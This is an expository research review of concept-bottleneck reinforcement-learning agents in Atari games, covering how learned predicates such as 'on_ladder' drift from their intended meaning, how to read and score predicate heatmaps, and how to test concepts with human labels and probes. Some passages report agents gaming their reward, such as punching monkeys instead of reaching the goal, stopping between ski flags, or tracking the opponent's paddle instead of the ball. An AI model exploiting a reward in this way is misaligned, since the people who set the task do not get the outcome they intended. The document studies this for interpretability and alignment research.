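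Agents with fixed concepts also tend to punch monkeys rather than climb to the joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that choose actions from hand-coded relations such as distance and speed. (Delfosse also co-wrote the BlendRL and GRAIL papers.) They report that punching earns more in total than climbing, and that agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor. When they added a reward for progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level every time. These agents also scored higher (4050 ± 218, compared with 2777 ± 1332 without guidance), although the two groups had different concepts available. Punching may therefore be easier to learn than climbing, rather than more rewarding in the long run.

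### A bias towards the top platform

The third case is `on_ladder` in Kangaroo. In the GRAIL paper, Shindo and colleagues show two learned versions of this concept that are biased towards the top platform, even when the reference object is a ladder further down. They write that the "likely" cause is the disproportionately high reward for reaching the top, but did not test this. Such errors typically appeared when the alignment loss had too little weight.

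The explanation has a gap. The agent learns this predicate in the first stage of training, when only reaching the joey earns a reward, so that reward has no smaller one to outweigh. The reward's location may matter more than its size. Training first reinforces the last moves before the agent reaches the joey, so it could produce the same bias with a reward of any size.

If so, the biased meaning need not earn more than the correct one. The agent may have learned it near the reward and then got stuck. Researchers could change the size of the reward at the top and, in separate runs, add equal rewards for climbing the lower ladders. If only the second change removed the bias, the reward's location would explain the bias better than its size.

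### Return and goal completion in the full games

An agent's return does not show whether it did what the task is for. Rößler therefore also counts how often the agent reaches the joey in Kangaroo and rescues six divers in Seaquest, as do Shindo and colleagues. The figures below are averages per episode in the games with enemies. Each learned agent had three runs, and neither publication gives standard deviations for the hand-written concepts.

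| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: goals | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 2589 ± 82 | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 2216 ± 1210 | 0 ± 0 |
| Hand-written concepts | 5925 | 3.48 | 4706 | 0 |
| Learned concepts, ChatGPT's definitions as a guide | 4993 ± 4619 | 0.66 ± 0.21 | 334 ± 54 | 1.05 ± 0.66 |
| Learned concepts, Claude's definitions as a guide | 8155 ± 4615 | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 868 ± 447 | 0.87 ± 0.98 |

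In Kangaroo, the agents guided by Claude have the highest average return, but they lead the agents with hand-written concepts by only about half a standard deviation. With three runs, this is weak evidence that the learned meanings earn more reward. The difference in goals is much clearer, since the agents with hand-written concepts reached the joey more than four times as often.

The pattern is reversed in Seaquest. Agents with hand-written concepts earned by far the highest return but never completed a goal, while agents with learned concepts made about one rescue per episode and earned less than the neural network alone. Shindo and colleagues take this as a sign that learned concepts lead agents to pursue goals that other agents neglect. Rößler is more cautious because these agents hardly used their movement rules. The number of rescues also varied greatly between runs for the agents guided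 by Claude, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

The zero is surprising because, in the original BlendRL paper, Shindo and colleagues report a score of 4204 ± 10 in Seaquest and write that the agent uses its rules to collect divers and to surface when needed. An agent can do both without ever having six divers on board, but the score alone would not have shown that this was happening. Their Kangaroo score, 12619 ± 132, is not directly comparable with the table because Rößler changed the game so that the first level repeats, no coconuts fall from above, and the player starts on the middle or upper floor.

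### A change that a player might accept

Reward can also improve a concept's meaning. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the game Skiing, for example, deducts points as time passes and gives points for the flag pairs only at the end.

Claude's definition of `left_of_flag` produced broad horizontal bands that did not account for the skier's downhill movement. In agents that started from this definition, Shindo and colleagues found that the learned predicate had high values mainly to the left of the flag and above it on the screen, where the skier has not yet reached the flag, so `left_of_flag` had come to mean something like "left of the flag, with the flag still ahead".

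Agents that learned this meaning earned a higher return (−5021 ± 22) than agents that used Claude's definitions unchanged (−5388 ± 60; less negative is better). Learning the concepts did not improve the return with ChatGPT's definitions, where agents with learned concepts got −5253 ± 95 and those with fixed definitions got −5171 ± 124.

A skier would probably accept the change. Someone who says "steer right if you're left of the flags" means the next flags, since the ones already passed no longer matter.

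### Telling adaptation from drift

So reward can adapt a concept to a game, or make it drift from what people mean by its name. Distance from a language model's definition does not distinguish these cases, because useful changes also increase that distance. Three other criteria seem plausible, though none of these publications tests them on the learned predicates.

The most direct criterion is whether a person who knows the game would accept the concept's boundary, but informed people can disagree. In the full version of Seaquest, the predicate `close_by_enemy` became much wider during training. Rößler objects that it covers almost the whole scene and keeps the neural policy in control even when the enemy is far away. In the GRAIL paper, which Rößler co-authored, Shindo and colleagues describe the widening as well suited to the task because enemies enter from both sides and move horizontally.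 The two publications give the same returns and goals, so they presumably describe the same agents.

People can easily find a reason for a learned boundary once they have seen it. Players should therefore write down the boundary they expect beforehand, or judge several versions without knowing which one the agent learned.

For these agents, the test must be whether the predicate holds for a particular ladder when the player is on that ladder, and fails when the player is not. Checking that the area where the predicate holds moves with the ladder is not enough. The valuation functions receive only offsets, so the area for a predicate that means "on the ladder two floors above" also moves with its ladder.

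An example from Pong shows why the object matters. Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents had learned to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent follows the ball closely, with a 99.6 percent correlation between their vertical positions. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents played no better than random. Agents that had never received the opponent's position could play both versions. In the ordinary game they scored about the same as the others (17.5 ± 1.8 and 17.2 ± 1.9), so return there did not reveal the problem. This experiment tested the agents' decisions rather than the boundary of a learned predicate. The criterion would also miss `close_by_monkey`, which does respond to monkeys, but at too great a distance.

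Researchers could test whether a concept's meaning depends on the reward by removing the points for punching monkeys, keeping the reward for reaching the joey, and training the concept again. If `close_by_monkey` then shrank back to cover only the player's own floor, the wider boundary would have come from the points. The closest existing evidence is the Kangaroo experiment with an added reward. Its concepts were fixed, so it shows that a different reward changes what an agent does, but not what would happen to a learned meaning.

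The change must keep the task the same, because a concept may rightly mean something else in a different task. The change can also introduce a new distortion. When Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward in Skiing for the skier's position relative to the flags, the agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to add another reward for speed.

Together, the criteria suggest that a change is adaptation if it reflects how the game works, such as a skier being unable to go back uphill, and drift if only the scoring explains it. The verdicts below apply this distinction to the four main cases and are inferences from the published descriptions.

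| Predicate | Would a player accept the boundary? | Does it follow the right object? | Would it survive a change of reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left_of_flag` (Skiing) | Probably | Yes | Probably, as long as passing the flags is the task |
| `left_of_diver` (Seaquest) | Yes, but not the low values | Yes | Doubtful, if reward caused the low values |
| `close_by_monkey` (Kangaroo) | Probably not | Yes, but at too great a distance | Probably not |
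| `on_ladder` (Kangaroo) | No | No | Unknown |

`left_of_diver` is the hardest to classify. Its low values are harmless in the rule the agent learned them for, and may even help. But if someone added a rule such as "go right if left of a diver *and* the oxygen is high", the agent would multiply the two truth values, and the old preference for divers on the left would weaken the new rule too.

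## Reading a heatmap of a predicate

To judge whether a learned boundary is acceptable, a researcher needs to know where it lies. For a spatial predicate, a heatmap can show this by plotting the predicate's truth value at each position of one object relative to another. Most of the evidence on learned meanings in the previous sections comes from such heatmaps. They take a few lines of code to draw but are easy to misread.

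### Drawing the map

1. Choose a predicate and one reference object, for example `left_of_ladder` and the middle ladder, and keep that ladder where it is.
2. Lay a grid over the possible offsets between the player and the ladder. Measured in screen widths and heights, each offset lies between −1 and 1. With K points per side, the horizontal offset in column c is 2c/(K + 1) − 1, and the rows follow the same formula.
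3. Give each offset to the valuation function and record the truth value.
4. Colour each point by its truth value, for example from dark for 0 to bright for 1.
5. Lay the picture over the scene so that the zero offset falls on the ladder, and add the outlines of the platforms and ladders.

Shindo and colleagues set K to 49 when they compare functions during training, and the same grid can be used for a heatmap. The offsets run from −0.96 to 0.96 in steps of 0.04. On Kangaroo's 160 × 210 pixel screen, neighbouring points are 6.4 pixels apart horizontally and 8.4 vertically. For a ladder centred at (130, 100), the grid point (−0.40, 0.04) puts the player at (130 − 64, 100 + 8.4) = (66, 108.4). The grid is about twice as wide and twice as high as the screen, so only about a quarter of its points fall on the screen for any one ladder.

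A heatmap can show the whole valuation function, except between grid points, because the function has only two inputs. Nobody could tell what the predicate means from the network's 2305 parameters. The output should not change abruptly between neighboring grid points, since such a small network tends to produce smooth functions. A saliency map, by contrast, marks the pixels that most affect an agent's output, but covers only the one image it starts from.

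Predicates defined by hand or by a language model take the same two inputs as the learned ones, so researchers can plot them all the same way and compare them side by side. The maps need a shared colour scale. If each map's scale runs from its own lowest to highest value, a predicate that never exceeds 0.3 looks as bright as one that reaches 1.

### What the Kangaroo maps show

In the published maps, a white dot marks the ladder, and the bright area shows where the player has to be for the predicate to hold. For `left_of_ladder`, the bright area should be a band on the ladder's platform that starts at the ladder and runs left. `right_of_ladder` should be its mirror image, and `on_ladder` should be a small patch over the ladder. The hand-written functions produce these shapes, and Shindo and colleagues report that the functions agents learned with an alignment loss do too.

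A bright band on another platform means that the predicate has come to hold for the wrong ladder. When `on_ladder` has come to mean "on the ladder two floors above", "above" is relative to the ladder marked by the dot, not to the player. The predicate holds for the lowest ladder while the player is on the top one, so the bright patch is two floors above the dot. For "on the ladder one floor above on the opposite side", the patch is one floor above the dot, on the other side of the screen. Shindo and colleagues show two maps of `left_of_ladder` and one of `right_of_ladder` with the band on a platform where the ladder isn't.

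The language models' definitions pick out the right ladder but get the extent wrong. Rößler describes ChatGPT's `left_of_ladder` as a band that runs along nearly the full width of a floor but is too narrow vertically. Claude's covers almost the full height of a floor but stops some horizontal distance from the ladder. By Claude's definitions, a player beyond that distance is not left of the ladder, right of it, or on it. All three movement rules then have truth values near zero, and with equal weights the agent picks each action about a third of the time. Viewing the three heatmaps together therefore helps to check that every spot on a floor is bright in one of them.

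In the simplified Kangaroo, agents that used these definitions without any learning had low returns of 1112 ± 40 with ChatGPT's definitions and 910 ± 63 with Claude's, compared with 3683 with hand-written functions. This is consistent with the faults visible in the heatmaps, but the returns don't show which predicate caused the poor performance.

It is hard to tell from a heatmap whether the band of positions where a predicate holds is too narrow. The journal version of Shindo and colleagues' GRAIL paper includes example code that a language model wrote for `left_of_ladder`. The code requires a negative horizontal offset and a vertical offset of at most 8, presumably in pixels. The prompt that Rößler used gives the player a height of 24 pixels and the ladder a height of 35, and measures positions from the objects' centres. If both stand on the same floor, the player's centre is 5.5 pixels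 below the ladder's, so the player is inside the band with 2.5 pixels to spare. But on the 49 by 49 grid, only the row at zero offset falls inside the band, since the next rows are 8.4 pixels away. The map would show a line one row thick, slightly above the height at which the player walks. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the predicate never holds for a walking player.

### One ladder per map

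Some of the published Kangaroo maps have a dot for every ladder. These maps appear to combine the ladders, since both publications describe bands along each floor. A combined map shows when the rule's condition is true, but it may not show which ladder makes it true.

For example, the version of `on_ladder` that holds at only three offsets, and never for the ladder the player is on, has the same combined map as the correct function, with a bright patch on each of the three ladders and nothing elsewhere. Separate maps for each reference object show the error. When the reference object is the top ladder, the bright patches lie on the other two ladders. When it is the middle ladder, the patch lies on the top one, and when it is the lowest ladder, the whole screen is dark.

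Rößler uses one ladder per map for examples of misaligned concepts, as do Shindo and colleagues. For the agents that learned from reward alone, Rößler also prints maps of the most likely action at each position. Such an action map shows where a wrong meaning leads to a wrong move, but like a combined map, it doesn't show which ladder counted, because the "or" has already discarded that information.

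### Which agent the map comes from

The maps of the learned Kangaroo concepts come from the best-performing of three training runs. Shindo and colleagues write that the other runs gave similar patterns with slightly different boundaries, and cite the small standard deviations of the returns. They may well be right about the patterns, but the returns are weak support, because functions with different meanings can produce the same return. They also tried four strengths of the alignment loss and reported the best setting. The maps therefore show what the method can achieve, but judging how often it does so would require the maps from every run. Rößler prints the maps from all three runs for the agents without an alignment loss, and the differences between those runs were an important part of the finding.

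### Two readings of "close by enemy"

People can agree on what a heatmap looks like and still disagree about whether it is good. In Seaquest, for example, Shindo and colleagues see the widened `close_by_enemy` as a sensible adaptation to enemies that move horizontally, while Rößler objects that the predicate covers almost the whole scene.

Rößler and the GRAIL paper almost certainly describe the same agents, because the returns, the numbers of goals and the strength of the alignment loss all match. The two sources give different figures for some other agents, which makes a coincidence even less likely. For example, for agents that used Claude's definitions unchanged in the simplified Seaquest, Rößler reports a return of 103, while the GRAIL paper reports 559. The maps could still come from different runs of the same agents.

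The objects' sizes help to judge between the readings. In Rößler's prompt, the player's submarine is 11 pixels high, a shark 7 and an enemy submarine 11. A shark can therefore hit the player only if their centres are less than 9 pixels apart vertically, and an enemy submarine only if they are less than 11 apart. On the grid, that is the row at zero offset and one row on either side. If the predicate had adapted to horizontal movement, its map should have bright points far to the left and right but only in a few rows. The player can also move up or down into an enemy's path, which would explain some extra height but not brightness over almost the whole scene.

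Counting the bright points in each row would show which description is more accurate, but neither publication reports these counts. Shindo and colleagues describe the map of the *hand-written* function as largely uniform and consider this a fault. If Rößler's description is right, the learned function has much the same fault.

A wide area may also be justified for a reason unrelated to its shape. An enemy 60 pixels to the left may be approaching or swimming away, but the valuation function receives the same two numbers either way. To avoid missing an approaching enemy, it would have to treat both as close. A wide area could therefore be the best compromise available with these inputs and still poorly match what people mean by "close by".

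An anonymous reviewer of Shindo and colleagues' submission to *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* proposed a third reading, which applies to all of the learned maps. On this reading, a heatmap shows that training has fitted a predicate's extension to the game, but not that the agent has discovered what concept the predicate stands for. People and language models supplied the predicates, the rules that use them, and the definitions behind the alignment loss. The reviewer would therefore call the result calibration rather than autonomous grounding.

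This seems right, and it affects how much the title above a map counts as evidence. The title `left_of_ladder` comes from the researchers. The reviewer suggests shuffling the language model's definitions among the predicates and retraining to find out how much of the result comes from those definitions. A simpler check on the maps would be to remove the titles and ask people who know the game to name the predicate each map shows.

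### From looking to measuring

Researchers are less likely to see only what they expect in a heatmap if they measure how well it matches the intended concept. To do this, they need a reference map that gives the intended truth value r at each grid point, which they compare with the learned value v.

Pointwise cross-entropy is the measure that Shindo and colleagues use in their alignment loss. At each point it is

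−[r · log v + (1 − r) · log(1 − v)],

and the score is the average over all points. Lower is better, and a confident error costs a great deal. The root mean square error is gentler. It squares the difference between r and v at each point, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it can never exceed 1. Overlap ignores the exact values. It applies a cut-off, here 0.5, and divides the number of points where both maps are true by the number where at least one is.

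This example uses a small grid with three rows and five columns. The rows are the floor above the ladder's, the ladder's own floor and the floor below. The columns give the player's horizontal position, from two steps left of the ladder, through in line with it, to two steps right. The reference for `left_of_ladder` is 1 at the two left-hand points on the ladder's floor and 0 at the other 13. The table compares five invented maps with this reference.

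| Learned map | Cross-entropy | Root mean square error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct band: 0.9 at the two reference points, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Cut off: 0.9 only at the reference point nearer the ladder, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wrong floor: 0.9 at the two left-hand points one floor below, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Dark: 0.1 everywhere | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0 |
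| Pale: 0.6 at the two reference points, 0.4 elsewhere | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1 |

For the map that is cut off, 14 points are nearly right and have a loss of 0.105 each, while the missing point has a loss of 2.303, so the average loss is (14 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 15 ≈ 0.25.

Cross-entropy and overlap rank the last two maps in opposite orders. Cross-entropy is better for the dark map, where the predicate never holds, than for the pale map, which has exactly the right shape. Overlap favors the pale map, but it cannot distinguish a predicate that holds for the wrong ladder from one that never holds. Which measure to prefer depends on the purpose. Overlap is suited to testing what the predicate means, while the exact values matter for what the agent does, because the agent multiplies them by the weights of its rules.

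A dark map has a greater advantage when the reference region is small. On the full grid, `on_ladder` should hold at perhaps a dozen of the 2401 points. A function that returns 0.01 everywhere would then have an average cross-entropy of about 0.03, which looks excellent even though the learned predicate never holds. Reporting separate averages for points inside and outside the reference region reveals this failure.

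Cross-entropy can also mislead when the reference is partly true. If r and the learned value are both 0.6 at some point, the cross-entropy there is 0.67 rather than 0. A researcher should therefore subtract the reference map's cross-entropy with itself.

### Where the reference comes from

A score is only as good as its reference map. If the reference is a language model's definition, a learned function gets a worse score for correcting that definition's mistakes. A hand-written function is a better reference, but it reflects one programmer's view of where a vague concept stops applying.

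To measure what people generally mean by a spatial term, psychologists place an object at different positions around a reference object and ask people how well a term such as "left of" fits each position. Logan and Sadler did this in 1996. The average ratings form a map, often called a spatial template, in the same format as a heatmap of a predicate. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would make the two directly comparable.

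Research suggests that simple geometric definitions of spatial terms don't match human judgement well. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024), a study of AI models that answer questions about images, summarises earlier findings on the terms' "regions of acceptability". An object slightly to the front-left, for example, can still count as "in front". The regions vary between people and situations, and are neither separate quarters of the surrounding space nor overlapping halves. The study uses root mean square error to compare the models' tendency to answer "yes" with a reference for these regions.

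*A Pooling Approach to Modelling Spatial Relations for Image Retrieval and Annotation* (2014) describes a system that searches images by spatial relations, using learned templates. Its developers take these templates to reflect how people use the words. The templates for "above" and "below" were more focused than the regions in an earlier hand-made rule. Those for "left" and "right" were not quite mirror images, and even those for "below" and "under" differed slightly.

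The choice of region strongly affects the scores. On the 49 by 49 grid, "left" covers 1176 points if it means the whole left half, but 576 if it means only the quarter where the player is more grid steps to the left than up or down. The overlap between these two definitions is 576 / 1176 ≈ 0.49, so an overlap of 0.5 with some reference for "left of" doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has learned the wrong concept. How much people agree with each other is a better standard. If one person's map typically has an overlap of 0.7 with the average of the others, nobody should expect more than that from an agent.

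General ratings of "left of" would still be the wrong reference for Kangaroo, where the player also has to be on the ladder's platform, so a correct learned band would look far too narrow in comparison. Someone would have to collect ratings for the game by showing players a still image with one ladder marked and asking how well "left of this ladder, so that you can walk right to reach it" fits. Neither Rößler nor Shindo and colleagues collected such ratings.

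### Positions the player never reaches

A heatmap gives equal space to every offset, including those that never occur in the game. While walking, the player can be on the same floor as a ladder, or one or two floors above or below it. If the floors are evenly spaced, these five relative heights cover about five of the grid's 49 rows. Climbing adds some points in between, but most of the map shows truth values that never affected an action during training.

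Reward cannot have directly shaped the heatmap's values at positions the agent never visits. If the agent was trained with an alignment loss, those values come largely from the language model's definition, because the loss covers the whole grid. Without that loss, the network extrapolates them from what it learned elsewhere. An odd bright patch in mid-air may therefore be harmless, and a tidy shape there is not evidence that the agent learned anything from playing.

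Rößler suggests replacing the fixed grid in the alignment loss with states that the agent observes. Similarly, for a heatmap, one could record the offsets that occur during play and fade out the rest, or weight each point in the score by how often it occurs. The full map is still worth keeping, since a patch that is harmless now may cause a wrong action in a new level with ladders in other places.

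### More inputs and more objects

Each additional input multiplies the number of grid points by 49. Rößler notes that if ladders had different heights, the valuation function should take the height into account. That would give three inputs and 117,649 points. A predicate such as "between", which relates the player to two other objects, has four inputs and about 5.8 million points. A computer can still evaluate that many points, but a flat picture can't show them.

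A researcher can fix two of the four inputs and draw a map for the other two, but covering every combination of the fixed values would take 2,401 maps. A coarser grid with 11 points per side needs only 14,641 evaluations for all four inputs, but its points are about 27 pixels apart horizontally. That is more than three times the width of a ladder, so an entire `on_ladder` patch could fall between two columns.

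Some intended meanings also depend on more than one reference object, even when the function accepts only one. In Skiing, for example, the midpoint between two flags depends on the positions of both. A heatmap around one flag can fully show the learned function, but if the distance between the flags varies, no shape on it can match the intended meaning exactly.

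## Scoring a concept against human labels, and probing agents that have no named concepts

A heatmap shows where a predicate holds, but someone still has to judge whether those are the right places. A more direct test is to sample scenes from the game, ask people which objects the predicate holds for, and compare their answers with the learned truth values. This also works for valuation functions with too many inputs to plot. If an agent has no named concepts, testers can use the same labels to train a probe to look for the concept in the agent's hidden activations.

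### One object at a time

For `on_ladder` in Kangaroo, the test could go as follows:

1. Save states while the agent plays. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so keep only a small random share.
2. Show a person each state three times, each time with a different ladder marked, and ask whether the player is on *that* ladder. Don't show the learned truth value.
3. Give the same player–ladder pairs to the valuation function and count any value above 0.5 as a yes.
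4. Compare the answers pair by pair.

Asking only whether the player is on *some* ladder, and comparing the answer with the output of the "or", would be quicker but would miss the most important error, as a combined heatmap does. The three-offset version of `on_ladder` would be scored as correct in every state.

Suppose people label 400 states, which makes 1,200 pairs, and the player is on a ladder in 60 of the states. The predicate is then true of 5 percent of the pairs, so a detector that always answers no is right 95 percent of the time. Accuracy says little about such a rare concept, and testers therefore use three other measures:

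- Precision is the share of the detector's yes answers that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the true cases that the detector finds.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

The table compares four invented detectors. The false alarms in the last row all occur in different states where the player is not on a ladder.

| Detector | Accuracy for "some ladder" | Accuracy per pair | Precision | Recall | F1 |
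|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 85% | 95% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes | 15% | 5% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Right moment, wrong ladder | 100% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds 48 of the 60 cases, with 24 false alarms | 91% | 97% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The detector that always picks the wrong ladder scores best of the four on the "some ladder" question, and even its accuracy per pair is 90 percent. Only precision and recall show that it never finds the right ladder. Recording which ladder the predicate held for instead also helps. If nearly all the false alarms concern the ladder two floors below the player, the concept has a definite but wrong meaning and isn't just noisy.

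With only 60 true cases, a measured recall of 0.80 means the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and the uncertainty is larger if the 60 states come from only a few climbs. The tester can find more true cases by labelling pairs with a high learned value, but that sample measures only precision. Measuring recall also requires a random sample of pairs with low values, because they include the cases the detector misses.

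### Where the labels come from

People who know the game can judge what a concept is supposed to mean, but labelling is slow, and tired people make mistakes. Many researchers therefore compute labels from the simulator's state. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), whose *LICORICE* method trains agents with few concept labels, describe one set-up as perfect human annotation, but its labels come from the games' source code or memory. Such labels are quick to produce and mostly exact for something like an object's position. For `on_ladder`, however, a programmer has to choose the cut-off, which is also a drawback of a hand-written reference map.

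Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a third source of labels. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label scenes from several games and checked its answers against the simulator. In DynamicObstacles, where the agent has to avoid balls on a 3 by 3 grid, 13 percent of its answers were wrong. In DoorKey, where the agent fetches a key to open a door, 30 percent were wrong. When asked whether the door was open, GPT-4o was wrong 38 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. It failed almost completely in Pong, where it had to estimate positions and speeds from four frames. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

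Agents that learned from GPT-4o's labels had about the same error as GPT-4o itself, 31 percent in DoorKey and 13 percent in DynamicObstacles. Ye and colleagues could see this because they tested against the simulator. If they had tested against GPT-4o's labels, any mistakes the agents had copied would have counted as correct.

Small errors in the labels also greatly lower a concept's measured score when the concept is rare. Suppose the labels in the ladder example are right for 95 percent of the true pairs and 95 percent of the false ones. Then 57 of the 60 true pairs are labeled yes, but so are 57 of the 1,140 false ones. A perfect concept scored against these labels has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.66, lower than the imperfect detector in the table gets with correct labels.

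Some training methods can tolerate such noise. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained simulated robot arms using a vision-language model that outlined the object to be grasped or moved. They made the policy reconstruct these outlines from its own representation of the camera image, as a side task, instead of giving it the outlines as input. In four of five tasks, this worked better than every alternative they tried. A test has no comparable remedy for noise, so a few hundred careful labels are better than many thousands of doubtful ones.

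### Concept accuracy and return

Concept bottleneck agents are well suited to comparing concept accuracy with return because every decision passes through the named concepts. Training earlier versions of these agents required a label for every state the agent visited, which came to between 1 and 15 million labels per game in the comparisons by Ye and colleagues.

LICORICE requests a small number of labels over several rounds. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy, and the algorithm keeps a random selection of the states, typically one in ten. Five concept models then predict the concepts in these states, and the algorithm requests labels for the states where the models disagree most. Next, it trains the concept layer on all the labels so far, freezes it, and trains the rest of the policy on reward. Because the states come from the agent's current policy, the labels cover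 situations that an untrained agent would not have reached.

The table shows the return as a share of what an agent with perfect concepts gets, and the share of concept predictions that were wrong.

| Game | Labels | Return | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Pong | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Pong | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
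| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

In Pong, the agent reached 99 percent of the best return while getting about two thirds of its concept values wrong. The ball's position and speed each have 88 or 176 possible values, and Ye and colleagues counted every near miss as an error, whereas in Boxing they accepted anything within 5 pixels. A ball position that is always two pixels too low would be wrong every time, but the policy could use it just as well as the correct one. The error rate doesn't distinguish this harmless error from a serious one, so a tester should also report how far off the predictions are.

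Agents can also have accurate concepts and still perform poorly. When Ye and colleagues switched off the step that picks the most informative states, the agents in DynamicObstacles still had a concept error of 0.00 but got only 58 percent of the best return. This may be because the researchers measured each agent's error in the states that agent visited. In this game, an agent can avoid a negative return by standing still, which probably makes its concepts easier to get right. A fair comparison of two agents' concepts requires testing both on the same states.

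Rare errors can also greatly reduce an agent's return if they occur in the wrong states. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) prove this for the worst case in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They take the two states whose actions differ most in value and, in one of them, flip every concept that distinguishes it from the other. The policy then receives the same concepts in both states and can't respond differently, yet each concept is wrong in at most one additional state. The loss in return depends on how often the agent meets these states.

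Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced concept layers for teams of agents. They trained the defending team in a game of tag, in which attackers try to reach a goal and players can tag opponents who are close and in front of them. An expert defined five concepts:

- Range: is the opponent close enough to tag?
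- Strategy: are the attackers coming from the left, from the right, or moving at random?
- Target: which opponent should this agent pursue?
- Orientation and Position: at what angle and distance is each opponent?

In the "hard" version, the action depends only on these concepts. The "soft" version uses only Range, Strategy and Target, but adds a residual layer that passes on other information. The table gives the defenders' win rates in simulation.

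| Team size | Hard | Soft | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

These figures are rough because each entry is based on two training runs. The soft version also had fewer concepts to learn from. Still, the hard version performs much better than the agents without concepts at every team size.

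Its concepts were also fairly accurate in simulated two-against-two games, with an error of 0.07 for Strategy and 0.20 for Target. The mean squared error for Orientation was 0.10, or a typical error of about 18 degrees. When the researchers moved the same agents to real robots, the errors rose to 0.53 for Strategy, 0.92 for Target and 3.48 for Orientation, and the win rate fell to 0.25.

These errors should be compared with those from random guessing. Strategy has three values, so a random guess would be wrong about 67 percent of the time, and an error of 0.53 is only slightly better. For Orientation, errors spread evenly over all directions would give a mean squared error of π²/3 ≈ 3.29, so on the robots this concept was no better than a guess. For Target, a random guess between two opponents would be wrong half the time, so an error of 0.92 suggests that the agents were systematically picking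 the wrong one. However, with only 20 episodes on the robots, this could have a trivial cause.

For Range, by contrast, Zabounidis and colleagues report an error of 0.03 on the robots, about the same as in simulation. The concept may really have transferred to the robots. But opponents are probably seldom within range, so a detector that always outputs "not in range" might also be wrong only 3 percent of the time. Recall would show which explanation is right, but they report only the overall error.

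### Probing hidden activations

Many agents have no concept layer. The neural half of Rößler's agents, for example, turns each scene into 512 unlabelled numbers. To find out whether these contain a concept, a researcher can train a probe in three steps. The agent plays while the researcher records its activations, h, and someone labels each state. Then the researcher fits a small model to predict the label from the activations, usually a linear one,

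p = σ(w · h + b),

where w assigns a weight to each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on episodes that it has not seen. The agent itself doesn't change.

For relations between objects, the researcher has to train a separate probe for each object, such as one for "on the lowest ladder" and another for "on the middle ladder". A valuation function returns a separate value for each ladder, but none of the 512 numbers is assigned to a particular ladder. A single probe for "on a ladder" would bring back the "some ladder" problem.

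In a well-known early example, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They took many of their labels from a conventional chess engine, which computes quantities such as king safety, and probed different layers of the network at different points in its training. Many human concepts became easier to read off the activations as AlphaZero improved.

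*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) applies the method to a model that controls robot arms. Its probes predict how the state will change over the next few steps. They include a linear version and a more flexible one, to check whether a weighted sum is enough to make this prediction.

### What a probe can learn by itself

The main weakness of the method is that the probe is itself a trained model. If the activations preserve everything in the image, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any concept visible in the image, whether or not the agent represented it.

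Even a linear probe can recover information that a network never learned to represent. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed points from a square through an untrained network with random weights. With about 100 units, a linear probe could already recover a point's coordinates almost perfectly. This works because the network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some weighted sum of its units' outputs comes close to almost any smooth function. An agent's 512 activations are more than enough for the same thing to happen, so a researcher should always train the same probe on an untrained copy of the agent and report the difference.

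Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest the reverse test, predicting the activations from the concept. In a 1,024-unit network they trained to represent position, the coordinates explained up to 99 percent of the variation in the activations, compared with about 20 percent in the random network, although the ordinary probe scored close to 1 in both. This test may be too strict for a single yes-or-no concept in a game-playing agent. The activations also have to represent enemies, platforms and much else, so `on_ladder` could explain only a small part of their variation even if the agent represents it well.

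Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different check, which they applied to probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

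| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large one can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The language model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0).

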